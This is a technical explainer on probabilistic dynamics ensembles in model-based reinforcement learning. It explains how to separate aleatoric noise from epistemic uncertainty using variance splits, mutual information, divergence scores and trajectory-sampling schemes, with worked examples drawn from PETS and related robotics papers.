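# Separating model ignorance from inherent noise in probabilistic dynamics ensembles

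## What a probabilistic dynamics ensemble predicts

A probabilistic dynamics ensemble is a set of neural networks, usually about five, that each predict the next state of a system, such as a real or simulated robot or vehicle, from its current state and the action a controller applies. Each network outputs a probability distribution over possible next states. The width of each distribution estimates the randomness in the system itself, called aleatoric uncertainty or noise. The differences between the networks' predictions estimate how much the training data leaves unknown about the system, called epistemic uncertainty or ignorance. More data reduces ignorance but not noise, so an engineer who confuses them may collect data that cannot help, or trust a model in conditions that its data never covered.

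The method belongs to model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns from the rewards that follow its actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict the effects of its actions.

### States, actions and transition laws

A state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and an action is a list of numbers that the agent sends to it. Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision at Speed*, worked with an 11.5-ton hydraulic excavator. Their sensors measured the positions and velocities of its joints, and each action set the electric currents to the valves that drive the boom, the stick, the telescopic extension and the shovel. They wrote the machine's behaviour as

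$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ the action, $f$ an unknown function and $w_t$ an unknown random disturbance. In probabilistic form this is the transition law $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state for a given state and action. A transition is one observed step: a state, an action and the next state that followed. A model of the law learns from a record of many transitions.

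An agent can also learn by trial and error without any such model, but on real hardware the trials are slow and sometimes dangerous. Roboticists usually train in a physics simulator instead. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) note in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that a fast and accurate simulator is laborious to build, and may be impossible where a robot has many contacts with its surroundings. A learned model replaces the simulator. The agent can use it to compare many candidate action sequences and then carry out only the start of the best one, or it can practise on simulated transitions. With 20 minutes of operating data from the excavator, Canales and colleagues obtained a controller about as accurate as earlier learned controllers that had needed 100 to 150 minutes.

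Any learned model is wrong somewhere, though, and an agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted reward tends to find the places where the model's errors make that prediction too high. Frauenknecht and colleagues call this model exploitation. It is the main reason researchers want a model that also estimates how reliable its predictions are.

### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the next state that more data cannot remove, for a given description of the state. For example, a robot's wheel may slip by a different amount on each run even when the state and the command are the same. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) lists slipping among the sources of randomness for a learning agent, along with noisy sensors and actions with inherently random outcomes, such as flipping a coin.

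Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the transition law, and more data would reduce it. For example, the excavator's controller limits its valve commands to half their range in the first learning episode for safety, then widens the limit by a tenth of the range per episode. Data from gentle commands alone don't determine how fast the boom moves at full command, because many functions $f$ fit those data equally well but differ beyond them. A few episodes at full command would resolve this uncertainty.

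Noise depends on both the system and the chosen state description, which is why its definition includes the words "for a given description of the state". The excavator has no sensors for hydraulic pressure. At two moments with identical joint positions and velocities, the pressures may differ, and the same command will then move the boom differently. To a model that receives only positions and velocities, this variation is noise, and more data cannot remove it. Canales and colleagues therefore include a short history of positions, velocities and commands in the state. This history carries information about the pressure, so part of what would have been noise becomes predictable.

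### One network: a mean and a variance

The design goes back to Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They wanted a simple substitute for Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights and take a lot of computation to train. To predict a number, they independently trained several networks that each output a mean and a variance. They tested this method on general prediction problems that involved no agents or dynamics.

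*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) applied the recipe to transitions. Its algorithm, PETS, is short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling", where trajectory sampling is the method of chaining predictions over many steps. Each network, or member, takes a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and outputs the mean $\mu_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_\theta(s_t, a_t)$ of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next state, where $\theta$ are the network's weights. The covariance is diagonal, so each component of the state has its own variance and the member predicts no correlation between the components' errors. Because the variance depends on the input, a member can represent a system that has little noise in some states and a lot in others. In practice the members predict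 the change in the state, which the program adds to the current state.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the negative log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, so that the observed next states become as probable as possible under the predicted Gaussians. For a diagonal covariance, and leaving out constants that do not affect the result, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{n} \sum_{i} \left[ \frac{(\mu_{i} - s_{n+1,i})^2}{\sigma_{i}^2} + \log \sigma_{i}^2 \right]$$

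Here $n$ runs over the transitions and $i$ over the components of the state, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the means and variances the network outputs for transition $n$. The fraction is the squared prediction error divided by the variance. Accurate mean predictions make it small, but so do large variances, so training on the fraction alone would push every variance towards infinity. The logarithm counteracts this because it grows with the variance.

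Suppose a member's prediction of one component is off by 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04. With a variance output of 0.01, the bracketed expression is $4 - 4.61 = -0.61$. With a variance of 1, it is 0.04. Its lowest value, $1 - 3.22 = -2.22$, occurs when the variance equals the squared error, 0.04. When the data hold many transitions from nearly the same state and action, the best variance is the average squared distance between the observed next states and the predicted mean. If the mean is right, that average is the variance of the noise, which is why researchers read the variance output as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

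Dividing by the variance also makes errors on noisy transitions count for less during training. Canales and colleagues hypothesize that this is one reason their model learned faster in simulation than the competing methods.

### Why a single network gives no measure of its own ignorance

The loss only has terms for recorded transitions, so training doesn't constrain the variance output at states and actions far from the data. Chua and colleagues saw it collapse to zero or explode there, and added bounds to contain it. Even close to the data, the variance output measures the scatter in the transitions, not how well the data determine the mean. Ten thousand transitions from a slippery floor leave it large, and a handful that happen to lie close together can leave it small.

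A more basic obstacle is that training produces one setting of the weights, while many others would have fitted the transitions about as well and would give different predictions away from the training data. Model ignorance is the range of those alternatives, and a single network contains only one of them. Consistent with this, the survey *World Models* (2026) describes single networks as prone to overconfidence on inputs unlike their training data.

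An ensemble samples a few of the possible models. In a demonstration, Chua and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a sine curve, with noise that varied along the curve, and left a gap in the middle of the range. They trained two ensemble members on these points, and the members' predictions agreed where there were data and tended to diverge elsewhere. The variance of the members' predicted means measures this disagreement and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

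### Five members and their mixture

Chua and colleagues found five members sufficient in all their experiments, the same number that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended as a default. Every member starts from its own random weights. In PETS, each member also trains on its own bootstrap sample, made by drawing $N$ times with replacement from the $N$ recorded transitions. The chance that a given transition appears at least once in a sample is $1 - (1 - 1/N)^N$, which approaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, as $N$ grows. Each member therefore misses more than a third of the distinct transitions, and the missing ones differ between members.

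Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had advised against resampling because neural networks tend to do better with more data. In their experiments, resampling made the results worse, and random starting weights and a random order of the data made the members different enough. Work on dynamics has often followed PETS and resampled anyway. Disagreement measures the differences that the training procedure happens to create between members, so a different procedure could give a different value on the same data.

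The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probability distributions, with equal weights:

$$\hat{p}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathcal{N}\big(s_{t+1};\, \mu_b(s_t, a_t),\, \Sigma_b(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

where $B$ is the number of members and $\mathcal{N}$ denotes a Gaussian. To draw a next state from this mixture, a program picks a member at random and then samples from that member's Gaussian. If the members' means lie close together, the mixture looks like one bell curve. If they lie far apart compared with the widths, it has several humps. Many applications replace the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, and that variance is the average variance output plus the disagreement.

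### The evidence from control

Chua and colleagues compared four types of model on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing with a robot arm, and running with a two-legged "half-cheetah". Each model was either a single network or an ensemble, and its networks output either a full Gaussian or only a point prediction.

| Model | Can represent noise | Can represent ignorance | Rank in control performance |
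|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | yes | yes | 1 |
| Single probabilistic network | yes | no | 2 |
| Ensemble of deterministic networks | no | yes | 3 |
| Single deterministic network | no | no | 4 |

The probabilistic ensemble performed best on every task except the pole and cart, followed closely by the two model types that represent only one kind of uncertainty. Performance depended more on the type of model than on the method of chaining predictions. PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, in fewer than 100 trials on every task. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times fewer samples than PPO and eight times fewer than SAC, a more sample-efficient model-free algorithm.

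In another test, they made the system itself random by adding Gaussian noise to the robot's chosen actions, with a standard deviation between 0 and 20% of the permitted action range. Probabilistic ensembles earned more reward than deterministic models under this noise, and their results varied less.

These tests measured reward. The planner in PETS scored each action sequence by its average reward over simulated futures, whose spread combined noise and ignorance. A model that attributed some of its ignorance to noise could therefore have done equally well. Chua and colleagues suggested using the epistemic part alone for exploration, but left that to future work.

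*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026), which studies a model that needs less computation, describes probabilistic ensembles as still widely used in model-based reinforcement learning, although they require training and running several networks. The excavator's model is a PETS ensemble with changes to the training and the planner. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that such an ensemble let the Mini Wheelbot, an unstable unicycle robot, learn to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly beat a conventional controller. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, train Gaussian members on bootstrap samples to compute expected rewards without simulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses the same kind of model to check whether an agent's actions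 are safe, treating the covariance as noise and the members' disagreement as lack of data.

### The mismatch alarm

An ensemble can also be used to detect changes in a system. The dynamics may change after deployment through mechanical wear, weather or the behaviour of other actors (Danesh and Fern, 2021, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*), and designers cannot foresee every such change. A mismatch is a difference between the real transition law and the learned one, and a mismatch alarm is a running test that signals one when a score passes a threshold. The score can use disagreement or the residual, which is the observed next state minus the ensemble's mean prediction. Disagreement depends only on the current state and the proposed action, so it is available before the agent acts, while the residual is available only afterwards. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution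 Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built an alarm of the residual type. It draws 200 samples from each of five members, measures the squared distance from each sample to the observed next state, and compares a summary of those distances with a threshold from held-out normal data. Either type of score can be misleading. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treats disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and warns against using it as a complete anomaly score. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a large residual may come from a changed system or from a transition that was always hard to predict.

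## Splitting the variance of a single prediction

The mixture's variance equals the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds even for untrained networks. How well the first term measures noise and the second measures ignorance depends on how well the members represent the real system.

### The law of total variance

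Take one component of the next state, and let member $b$ predict the mean $\mu_b$ and the variance $\sigma_b^2$. The mean of the mixture is the average of the members' means, $\bar\mu$. The average square of a draw from member $b$ is $\sigma_b^2 + \mu_b^2$, because a variance is the average square minus the squared mean. Averaging this over the members and subtracting $\bar\mu^2$ gives the variance of the mixture:

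$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \left(\sigma_b^2 + \mu_b^2\right) - \bar\mu^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \sigma_b^2}_{\text{average variance output}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b (\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

By the law of total variance, the variance of an ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' variances (the noise) plus the variance of their means (the disagreement). Suppose five members predict means of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, each with a variance of 0.04. The noise term is 0.04. The squared distances of the means from their average of 1.0 are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which average 0.02, so the disagreement term is 0.02. The total variance is 0.06, of which a third counts as ignorance.

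Variances are awkward to read because they have squared units, so *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) also takes the square root of the total. Unlike the variances, the standard deviations of the two parts do not sum to the total. In the example, they are 0.20 for noise and 0.14 for disagreement, but the total is 0.24.

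For a state with several components, the same derivation works with vectors and matrices. Sharma and Precup use this form to reduce the mixture to a single Gaussian:

$$\bar\Sigma = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \Sigma_b + \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (\mu_b - \bar\mu)(\mu_b - \bar\mu)^\top$$

If the members have diagonal covariances, as in PETS, the first matrix is diagonal too, but the second generally isn't. A member that predicts a higher speed than the others may also predict a position further along, and the off-diagonal entries capture this correlation. The means of five members can differ in at most four independent directions, so for a state with 11 components, the second matrix shows no disagreement in at least seven independent directions, whatever the data.

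### How rough an estimate from five members is

Dividing by $B$ gives the exact variance of this mixture. But the members are only a sample of the models that would fit the data, and the spread of a small sample around its own mean tends to understate the spread of the population. Dividing by $B-1$ corrects for this when the members are independent draws. In the example, it gives 0.10/4 = 0.025 instead of 0.02.

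The correction removes the bias but leaves the estimate very rough. If the members' means are independent draws from a Gaussian, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/(B-1)}$ times the true value, which is 71% for five members. The 95% confidence interval around 0.025 runs from about 0.009 to about 0.21, so the ignorance in the example could be anywhere from about a quarter of the noise to about five times the noise. With 32 members the standard error is still 25%, and reducing it to 10% would take 201. An early split of this kind, for agents that predict rewards, used only two members, according to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

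This roughness doesn't average out while a system runs, because the same five members make every prediction. If their predictions happen to be close together in some region of states, the disagreement stays too low for as long as the system remains there.

Disagreement also tends to underestimate the squared error of the ensemble's mean. Suppose the true mean is another independent draw from the same population as the five members' means, with variance $v$. The average of the five members has variance $v/5$, so its expected squared distance from the truth is $v + v/5$. The expected disagreement, computed with division by $B$, is only $v - v/5$. Even in this ideal case, the expected squared error is 1.5 times the expected disagreement, so an alarm threshold set directly from the total variance will be somewhat too tight.

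### The entropy version

Entropy, unlike variance, takes the whole shape of a distribution into account. For a probability density $p$, the differential entropy is $H(p) = -\int p(x) \ln p(x)\,dx$, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\tfrac12 \ln(2\pi e \sigma^2)$.

Depeweg and colleagues set out an entropy split alongside the variance split. They worked with Bayesian neural networks that receive an extra random input, which lets a network represent noise with two peaks. For an ensemble, their split becomes

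$$I(s_{t+1}; \theta) = H\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \mathcal{N}_b\Big) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_b H(\mathcal{N}_b)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_b$ is the Gaussian that member $b$ predicts. The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the average uncertainty within the members, read as noise. The difference is the mutual information between the next state and the model's parameters. It equals the expected drop in the entropy of the parameters after one observation of the next state. In other words, it measures how much one more transition from this state and action would teach the model.

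An ensemble represents uncertainty about the parameters as uncertainty about which of its $B$ members is right. The mutual information therefore lies between zero, when all members predict the same distribution, and $\ln B$, when their predictions don't overlap. *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances* (Kolchinsky and Tracey, 2017) reviews the bounds on mixture entropy that give these limits. For five members the maximum is 1.61 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms, while disagreement has no upper limit.

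Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the split helps to choose which data to collect. One test used the "wet-chicken" system, a simulated two-dimensional environment with irregular, partly two-peaked noise. In each of 150 rounds, the program collected a batch of data where its score was highest. The final log-likelihood on test data was 1.18 with mutual information as the score and 0.57 with total entropy. On a simpler problem with two-peaked noise, the two scores did about equally well because both rose in the same region. Mutual information also depends on more than the amount of data. In the wet-chicken system, it was highest at one edge of the state space where the dynamics are hard to learn, although the data were scarcest elsewhere.

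### Why the mixture has no closed form

The entropy of a single Gaussian is easy to calculate because the logarithm turns the exponential in its density into a quadratic, whose average depends only on the mean and the variance. The density of a mixture is a sum of exponentials, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't separate into simpler terms. The mixture's entropy has no known closed form, even though the entropy of each member does.

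A program can estimate the integral by drawing points from the mixture, using all the members to compute the mixture density at each point, and averaging the negative logarithms of these densities. The estimate approaches the true value as the number of points grows, but states with more components require more points. Depeweg and colleagues estimated entropies from the distances between neighbouring samples, which they note is difficult in many dimensions.

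Kolchinsky and Tracey replace the samples with distances between pairs of members. Applied to mutual information, their estimate is

$$\hat I = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \ln \frac{1}{B}\sum_j e^{-D(\mathcal{N}_i \| \mathcal{N}_j)}$$

where $D$ is a distance with a formula of its own. If $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the first density to the second under the first, the result is an upper bound. If $D$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, which depends on the overlap between the two densities, the result is a lower bound. In the example, the bounds are 0.38 and 0.12, and the true value is 0.20. The bounds close in on the truth when the members nearly coincide or lie far apart, and they are loosest in between, which is where the example falls.

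*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* (Berry and Meger, 2023) applied these estimates to simulated dynamics. Its ensemble members were normalizing flows, which reshape a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution, rather than plain Gaussian networks. Berry and Meger trained an ensemble, added the data with the highest scores, and measured the prediction error after 100 such batches. On Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 predicted values, sampling and the KL estimate gave nearly the same error (0.32 and 0.30), against 0.97 for random selection. On Humanoid, with 257 values, sampling did worse than random selection (10.71 against 6.59), while the KL estimate reached 3.4. The pairwise estimates also ran up to 100 times faster than sampling.

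### The logarithm of one plus the ratio

There is a simpler shortcut, which needs only the two terms of the variance split. If the mixture is close to a single Gaussian, its entropy is approximately that of a Gaussian with the same total variance. Subtracting the entropy of a member with variance equal to the noise term gives

$$I \approx \frac12 \ln\left(1 + \frac{\text{disagreement}}{\text{noise}}\right)$$

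Carrasco-Davis and colleagues reach the same expression from Bayesian statistics. Suppose an unknown mean has a Gaussian distribution with variance $v$, and a single observation of it has noise with variance $n$. After the observation, the variance of the mean is $vn/(v+n)$. The entropy falls by half the logarithm of the ratio of the old variance to the new, which is $\tfrac12\ln(1 + v/n)$. With $v = 0.02$ and $n = 0.04$, one observation reduces the variance to 0.013 and the entropy by 0.203 nats. The exact mutual information of the five-member mixture is 0.202 nats.

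The formula also shows why ignorance alone is a poor guide to which data to collect. If two quantities have equally uncertain means but one is much noisier, an observation of the less noisy one is more informative. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues report that their estimate of ignorance, used alone, did not give satisfactory results for choosing which stored experiences an agent should learn from again. An alarm should reflect how far the model's mean may be from the truth, so the disagreement itself, in the units of the state, may be more useful for that purpose than a ratio.

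The shortcut is accurate under three conditions. The members' variance outputs must be nearly equal, because the formula uses only their average. The means must be close together compared with the noise, or follow a roughly Gaussian pattern, so that the mixture has a single peak. The formula also applies to only one component of the state at a time. When the variance outputs are equal, the shortcut never falls below the true value, because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. With five widely separated members, it can far exceed the true value. Once the disagreement is more than 24 times the noise, the formula gives more than 1.61 nats, the maximum possible for five members.

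### Divergence scores

Several other scores for ignorance compare the members' whole distributions. Frauenknecht and colleagues list the average KL divergence from each member to the mixture and a pairwise comparison between members that has a closed form.

The average KL divergence of the members from the mixture equals the mutual information, because expanding the logarithm gives the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the members. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) call this quantity the Jensen-Shannon divergence in *Model-Based Active Exploration*. Their algorithm, MAX, plans towards states where the members' predictions differ most, so that the agent collects informative data. They show that this divergence equals the expected information from a transition.

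For two members with one-dimensional Gaussians, the pairwise KL divergence is

$$D_{KL}(\mathcal{N}_i \| \mathcal{N}_j) = \frac12\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_i^2} + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} - 1\right]$$

When all variance outputs are equal, the average divergence over all pairs of different members equals the disagreement (computed with $B-1$) divided by the noise. In the example this is 0.025/0.04 = 0.625. The divergence from $i$ to $j$ can differ from the divergence from $j$ to $i$, so the average includes both. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) gives this asymmetry, and the limit of two distributions at a time, as reasons to use the Jensen-Rényi divergence instead.

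Shyam and colleagues had introduced that score for the same type of ensemble, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence of Gaussian members has no closed form. They replaced the ordinary entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, $H_2(p) = -\ln \int p(x)^2 dx$. Squaring a mixture produces a sum of products of two Gaussians, and each product has a known integral, so no logarithm of a sum remains inside the integral. For a state with $d$ components, the score is

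$$-\ln\left[\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac12 (\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j)^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\right)}{|\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j|^{1/2}}\right] - \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{\ln|\Sigma_i|}{2} - \frac{d \ln 2}{2}$$

In the MAX paper's test on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, MAX explored faster than an otherwise similar method that used the variance between predicted trajectories. Both were faster than methods that did not plan their exploration. MAX's advantage seems to depend on the size of the ensemble. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) trained its versions of these methods with 32 members and found that MAX fell significantly behind the paper's own method, which does not use ensemble disagreement, as the ensemble shrank.

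A second example separates these scores more clearly. All five members predict a mean of 1.0, but four output a variance of 0.01 and the fifth outputs 0.16. The average output variance is again 0.04, but the members now differ only in their estimates of the system's noise.

| Score | Members differ in their means | Members differ in their variances | Largest possible value, five members | Changes with units |
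|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.02 | 0 | none | yes |
| Mutual information (average divergence from the mixture) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 | no |
| ½ ln(1 + disagreement/noise) | 0.20 | 0 | none | no |
| Average pairwise KL divergence | 0.63 | 1.41 | none | no |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 0.21 | about 0 | 1.61 | no |

Disagreement and the shortcut miss cases where the members differ only in their variance outputs. The mutual information happens to be the same in both examples, while the pairwise KL divergence is more than twice as high in the second. Shyam and colleagues call the Jensen-Rényi score functionally equivalent to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but in the second example it is −0.003. For two members with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 10, it falls to −0.09, although their predictions are very different. The score can be negative because the quadratic entropy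 of a mixture can be lower than the average quadratic entropy of its members, which is impossible for ordinary entropy.

Shyam and colleagues had already reduced the influence of the variance outputs by replacing each variance with 90% of a fixed upper bound plus 10% of the member's own output. They argued that in a nearly deterministic system, an agent could waste effort on matching tiny predicted variances. With this change, all the variances lie between 90% and 100% of the bound, so the score depends almost entirely on the distances between the means, measured against that bound. This makes the negative values unlikely, but it also removes most of what a divergence adds to plain disagreement.

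### Units and several components

Disagreement is in squared units of the state, so changing a joint's speed from radians to degrees per second multiplies its disagreement by about 3,280. In a sum over all components, the one with the largest numerical values therefore dominates. One remedy is to divide each component by its spread in the training data. Another is to divide it by the noise, but this relies on accurate variance outputs. The divergences avoid the problem because a change of units stretches the distances between the means and the widths of the Gaussians equally.

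With diagonal covariances, the KL divergence between two members is the sum of the divergences of the separate components, but mutual information doesn't add up this way. Suppose a state has 11 components, each with disagreement variance equal to half the noise variance, and the members differ along a single line, so that a member with a higher prediction for one component has a higher prediction for all. Adding the shortcut over the components counts this single disagreement 11 times and gives $11 \times 0.203 = 2.23$ nats, more than the ceiling of 1.61. The proper extension uses the ratio of the determinant of the total covariance to that of the noise covariance, and gives $\tfrac12\ln(1 + 5.5) = 0.94$ nats.

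The ceiling also causes a problem in high-dimensional states. If the members differed in each of Humanoid's 257 values by as much as they do in the first example, the average pairwise divergence would be about 160 nats. The mutual information would be almost exactly $\ln 5$, and it would stay there if the differences doubled. A score that is at its maximum everywhere cannot rank states or trigger a useful alarm. Berry and Meger's success on Humanoid suggests that their ensemble members did not differ this much everywhere.

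### What must hold for the terms to mean noise and ignorance

Even a perfectly computed score measures differences between the members. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) objects that this is not the same as ignorance, and that mutual information is more a measure of conflict between hypotheses. For example, one person might consider every bias of a coin equally likely, while another is certain that the coin has either two heads or two tails and considers the two equally likely. The first person seems to know less, yet the mutual information between the next toss and the bias is 0.19 nats for the first and 0.69 for the second. The variance of the predicted probability of heads ranks them the same way (1/12 against 1/4). The objection is sound if ignorance means having no idea. But an engineer using a dynamics model often needs to know only how much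 uncertainty the next observation would resolve, and both scores fit that narrower meaning.

Under this narrower meaning, the variance split separates noise from ignorance if the following conditions hold at the state and action in question.

1. The members behave like independent samples from a sound posterior, meaning the probability distribution over transition laws that remains after a correct update on the data.
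2. The model class contains the truth, so that some setting of a member's weights reproduces the real transition law, including the shape of its noise.
3. The variance outputs are right, so that their average equals the variance of the real noise.

The average of the members' predicted variances is then the noise, and the disagreement between their means estimates the squared error of the ensemble's mean, subject to the corrections for a small ensemble.

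The first condition is hard to meet because the training loss doesn't reward members for disagreeing. If they all start from the same weights and train on the same data in the same order, they end up identical, and the disagreement is zero however little data there is. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues warn of a milder version, in which a shared architecture and learning rule pull separately initialised members towards the same answer. Shyam and colleagues treat a bootstrap ensemble as an approximate posterior on the assumption that all members fit the data equally well. They claim only that members "could disagree" where the data don't support a generalisation. Depeweg and colleagues provide evidence that the quality of the posterior matters. They trained the same kind of network with several approximations and compared the results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method.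 One approximation split the variance much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did, but others, including the widely used variational Bayes, did not.

The second condition fails if the networks are too small, if the state description omits something predictable, or if the noise has a shape that a Gaussian cannot represent. For example, a ball that strikes an edge may bounce left or right. A Gaussian member that fits such data well places its mean in the middle, where the ball never goes, and gives a large variance. The variance may be correct while the prediction is badly wrong. With more data, the members' disagreement shrinks, but they converge on the same wrong prediction. Frauenknecht and colleagues state their version of the condition explicitly. They assume sufficient model capacity when they use ignorance as an indicator of model error, and an unbiased ensemble when they fuse its members into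 a single estimate of the real distribution.

The third condition can fail even when the other two hold, because a posterior based on few transitions may leave the noise uncertain, and the variance split has no term for that uncertainty. In the second example, the members' variance outputs differ by a factor of 16. More data could settle this disagreement, but the split assigns all of the 0.04 to noise. The problem is worse far from the data, where training doesn't constrain the variance outputs. A large output there inflates the noise term and lowers every score that divides by the noise, so the ratio can be small where the model's ignorance is greatest.

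## Keeping the two parts separate along a rollout

A controller that plans ahead needs predictions for many steps, but the one-step variance split covers only the first. Noise and disagreement between ensemble members both make the input to the second prediction uncertain, and this uncertainty carries forward into later predictions. By the tenth step, two simulated futures may be far apart because the system is noisy or because different members produced them. A program can tell these causes apart only if it records which member produced each future.

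### Particles that switch members and particles that keep one

PETS represents an uncertain future with particles, which are simulated copies of the system that all start in its current state. At each step, the program gives each particle's state and the planned action to one ensemble member, then moves the particle to a state drawn at random from the Gaussian that member predicts. Chua and colleagues found 20 particles enough in all their experiments. They defined two versions of this method, which is called trajectory sampling. In TS1, the program draws a new member for every particle at every step. In TS∞ ("TS-infinity"), each particle keeps one member for the whole rollout.

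Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0 and the ensemble has two members. Member A predicts a rise of 0.1 per step, member B predicts a fall of 0.1, and both predict a variance of 0.01 per step. Under TS∞, after two steps, member A's particles have a mean of 0.2 and member B's have a mean of −0.2, each with a variance of 0.02. The average variance within the groups, 0.02, is the inherent noise accumulated over the two steps. The variance of the two group means, 0.04, is the model ignorance.

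Under TS1, a particle can use A twice, A then B, B then A, or B twice. The means for these histories are 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. Grouping the particles by the member they used last gives group means of 0.1 and −0.1. Each group contains particles that used different members in the first step, and the disagreement between those members inflates the noise term.

| Particles and grouping | Noise term | Ignorance term | Total variance |
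|---|---|---|---|
| TS∞, by member | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| TS1, by the latest member | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TS1, by the full history | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Grouping by the full history restores the correct noise term, but it is impractical for longer rollouts. Five members and 30 steps allow about 10²¹ histories, so nearly every particle would be alone in its group. TS1 also underestimates the ignorance term, because a particle's errors partly cancel when it switches members. In the example, this term grows linearly with the number of steps under TS1, reaching 0.3 after 30 steps, and quadratically under TS∞, reaching 9.

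TS∞ is right only if the transition law stays fixed during the rollout, as Chua and colleagues assume. Each member is then a candidate for the one true law, and a member that is wrong now will be wrong in the same way at the next step. If the law changed at random from step to step, TS1 would be the better description. In the PETS experiments a step lasted 0.01 or 0.02 seconds, so 30 steps covered less than a second, and the laws of most physical systems don't change that quickly.

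Grouping the particles by member also introduces sampling error. With 20 particles and five members, each group has only four particles. Even if all members made identical predictions, noise would make the group averages differ, with a variance equal to a quarter of the noise variance. A program that doesn't subtract this amount counts some noise as ignorance.

### Whether PETS separates the two

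Chua and colleagues list the ability to isolate the two kinds of uncertainty among the advantages of PETS, but Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) state in *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that PETS does not distinguish them. The two statements concern different parts of the algorithm. The claim of separability applies to TS∞, where the particles of each ensemble member form a group, which provides the information needed for a split. The PETS planner does not use these groups, because it scores an action sequence by the average reward over all particles. Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) also note that researchers usually roll out such ensembles with TS1, which does not keep particles grouped by member.

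Keeping one member per particle does not separate ignorance from noise if the program then pools the particles. Radic Webster and Flach (2021), in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*, used TS∞ and penalised action sequences by the variance over all particles. They acknowledge that this variance does not completely separate the two, and mention in a footnote the variance of the members' averages as an estimate of ignorance. They tested the penalty on a simulated pole on a cart, after removing from the training data all transitions in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. With the penalty, the agent spent less time in the missing region but earned somewhat less reward. They describe no added noise in this task, so the test does not show how the penalty behaves in states that are noisy but well known. The penalty would also rise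 there, and the agent would avoid a region that the model already predicts as well as possible.

Huang and colleagues remove the noise from the rollout by moving each particle to its member's mean prediction, so that only differences between models spread the particles. Their method also creates differences within each member by switching off random neurons. They compared this with a version that kept the noise, using three training runs per condition. On the one-legged hopper, the average best return was 3,428 without the noise and 1,201 with it. On a simulated walker, it was 4,151 without the noise and 2,323 with it. Removing the noise did not help on a pushing task. Chua and colleagues had found only minor differences between ways of chaining predictions, and three runs are too few to settle whether removing the noise helps.

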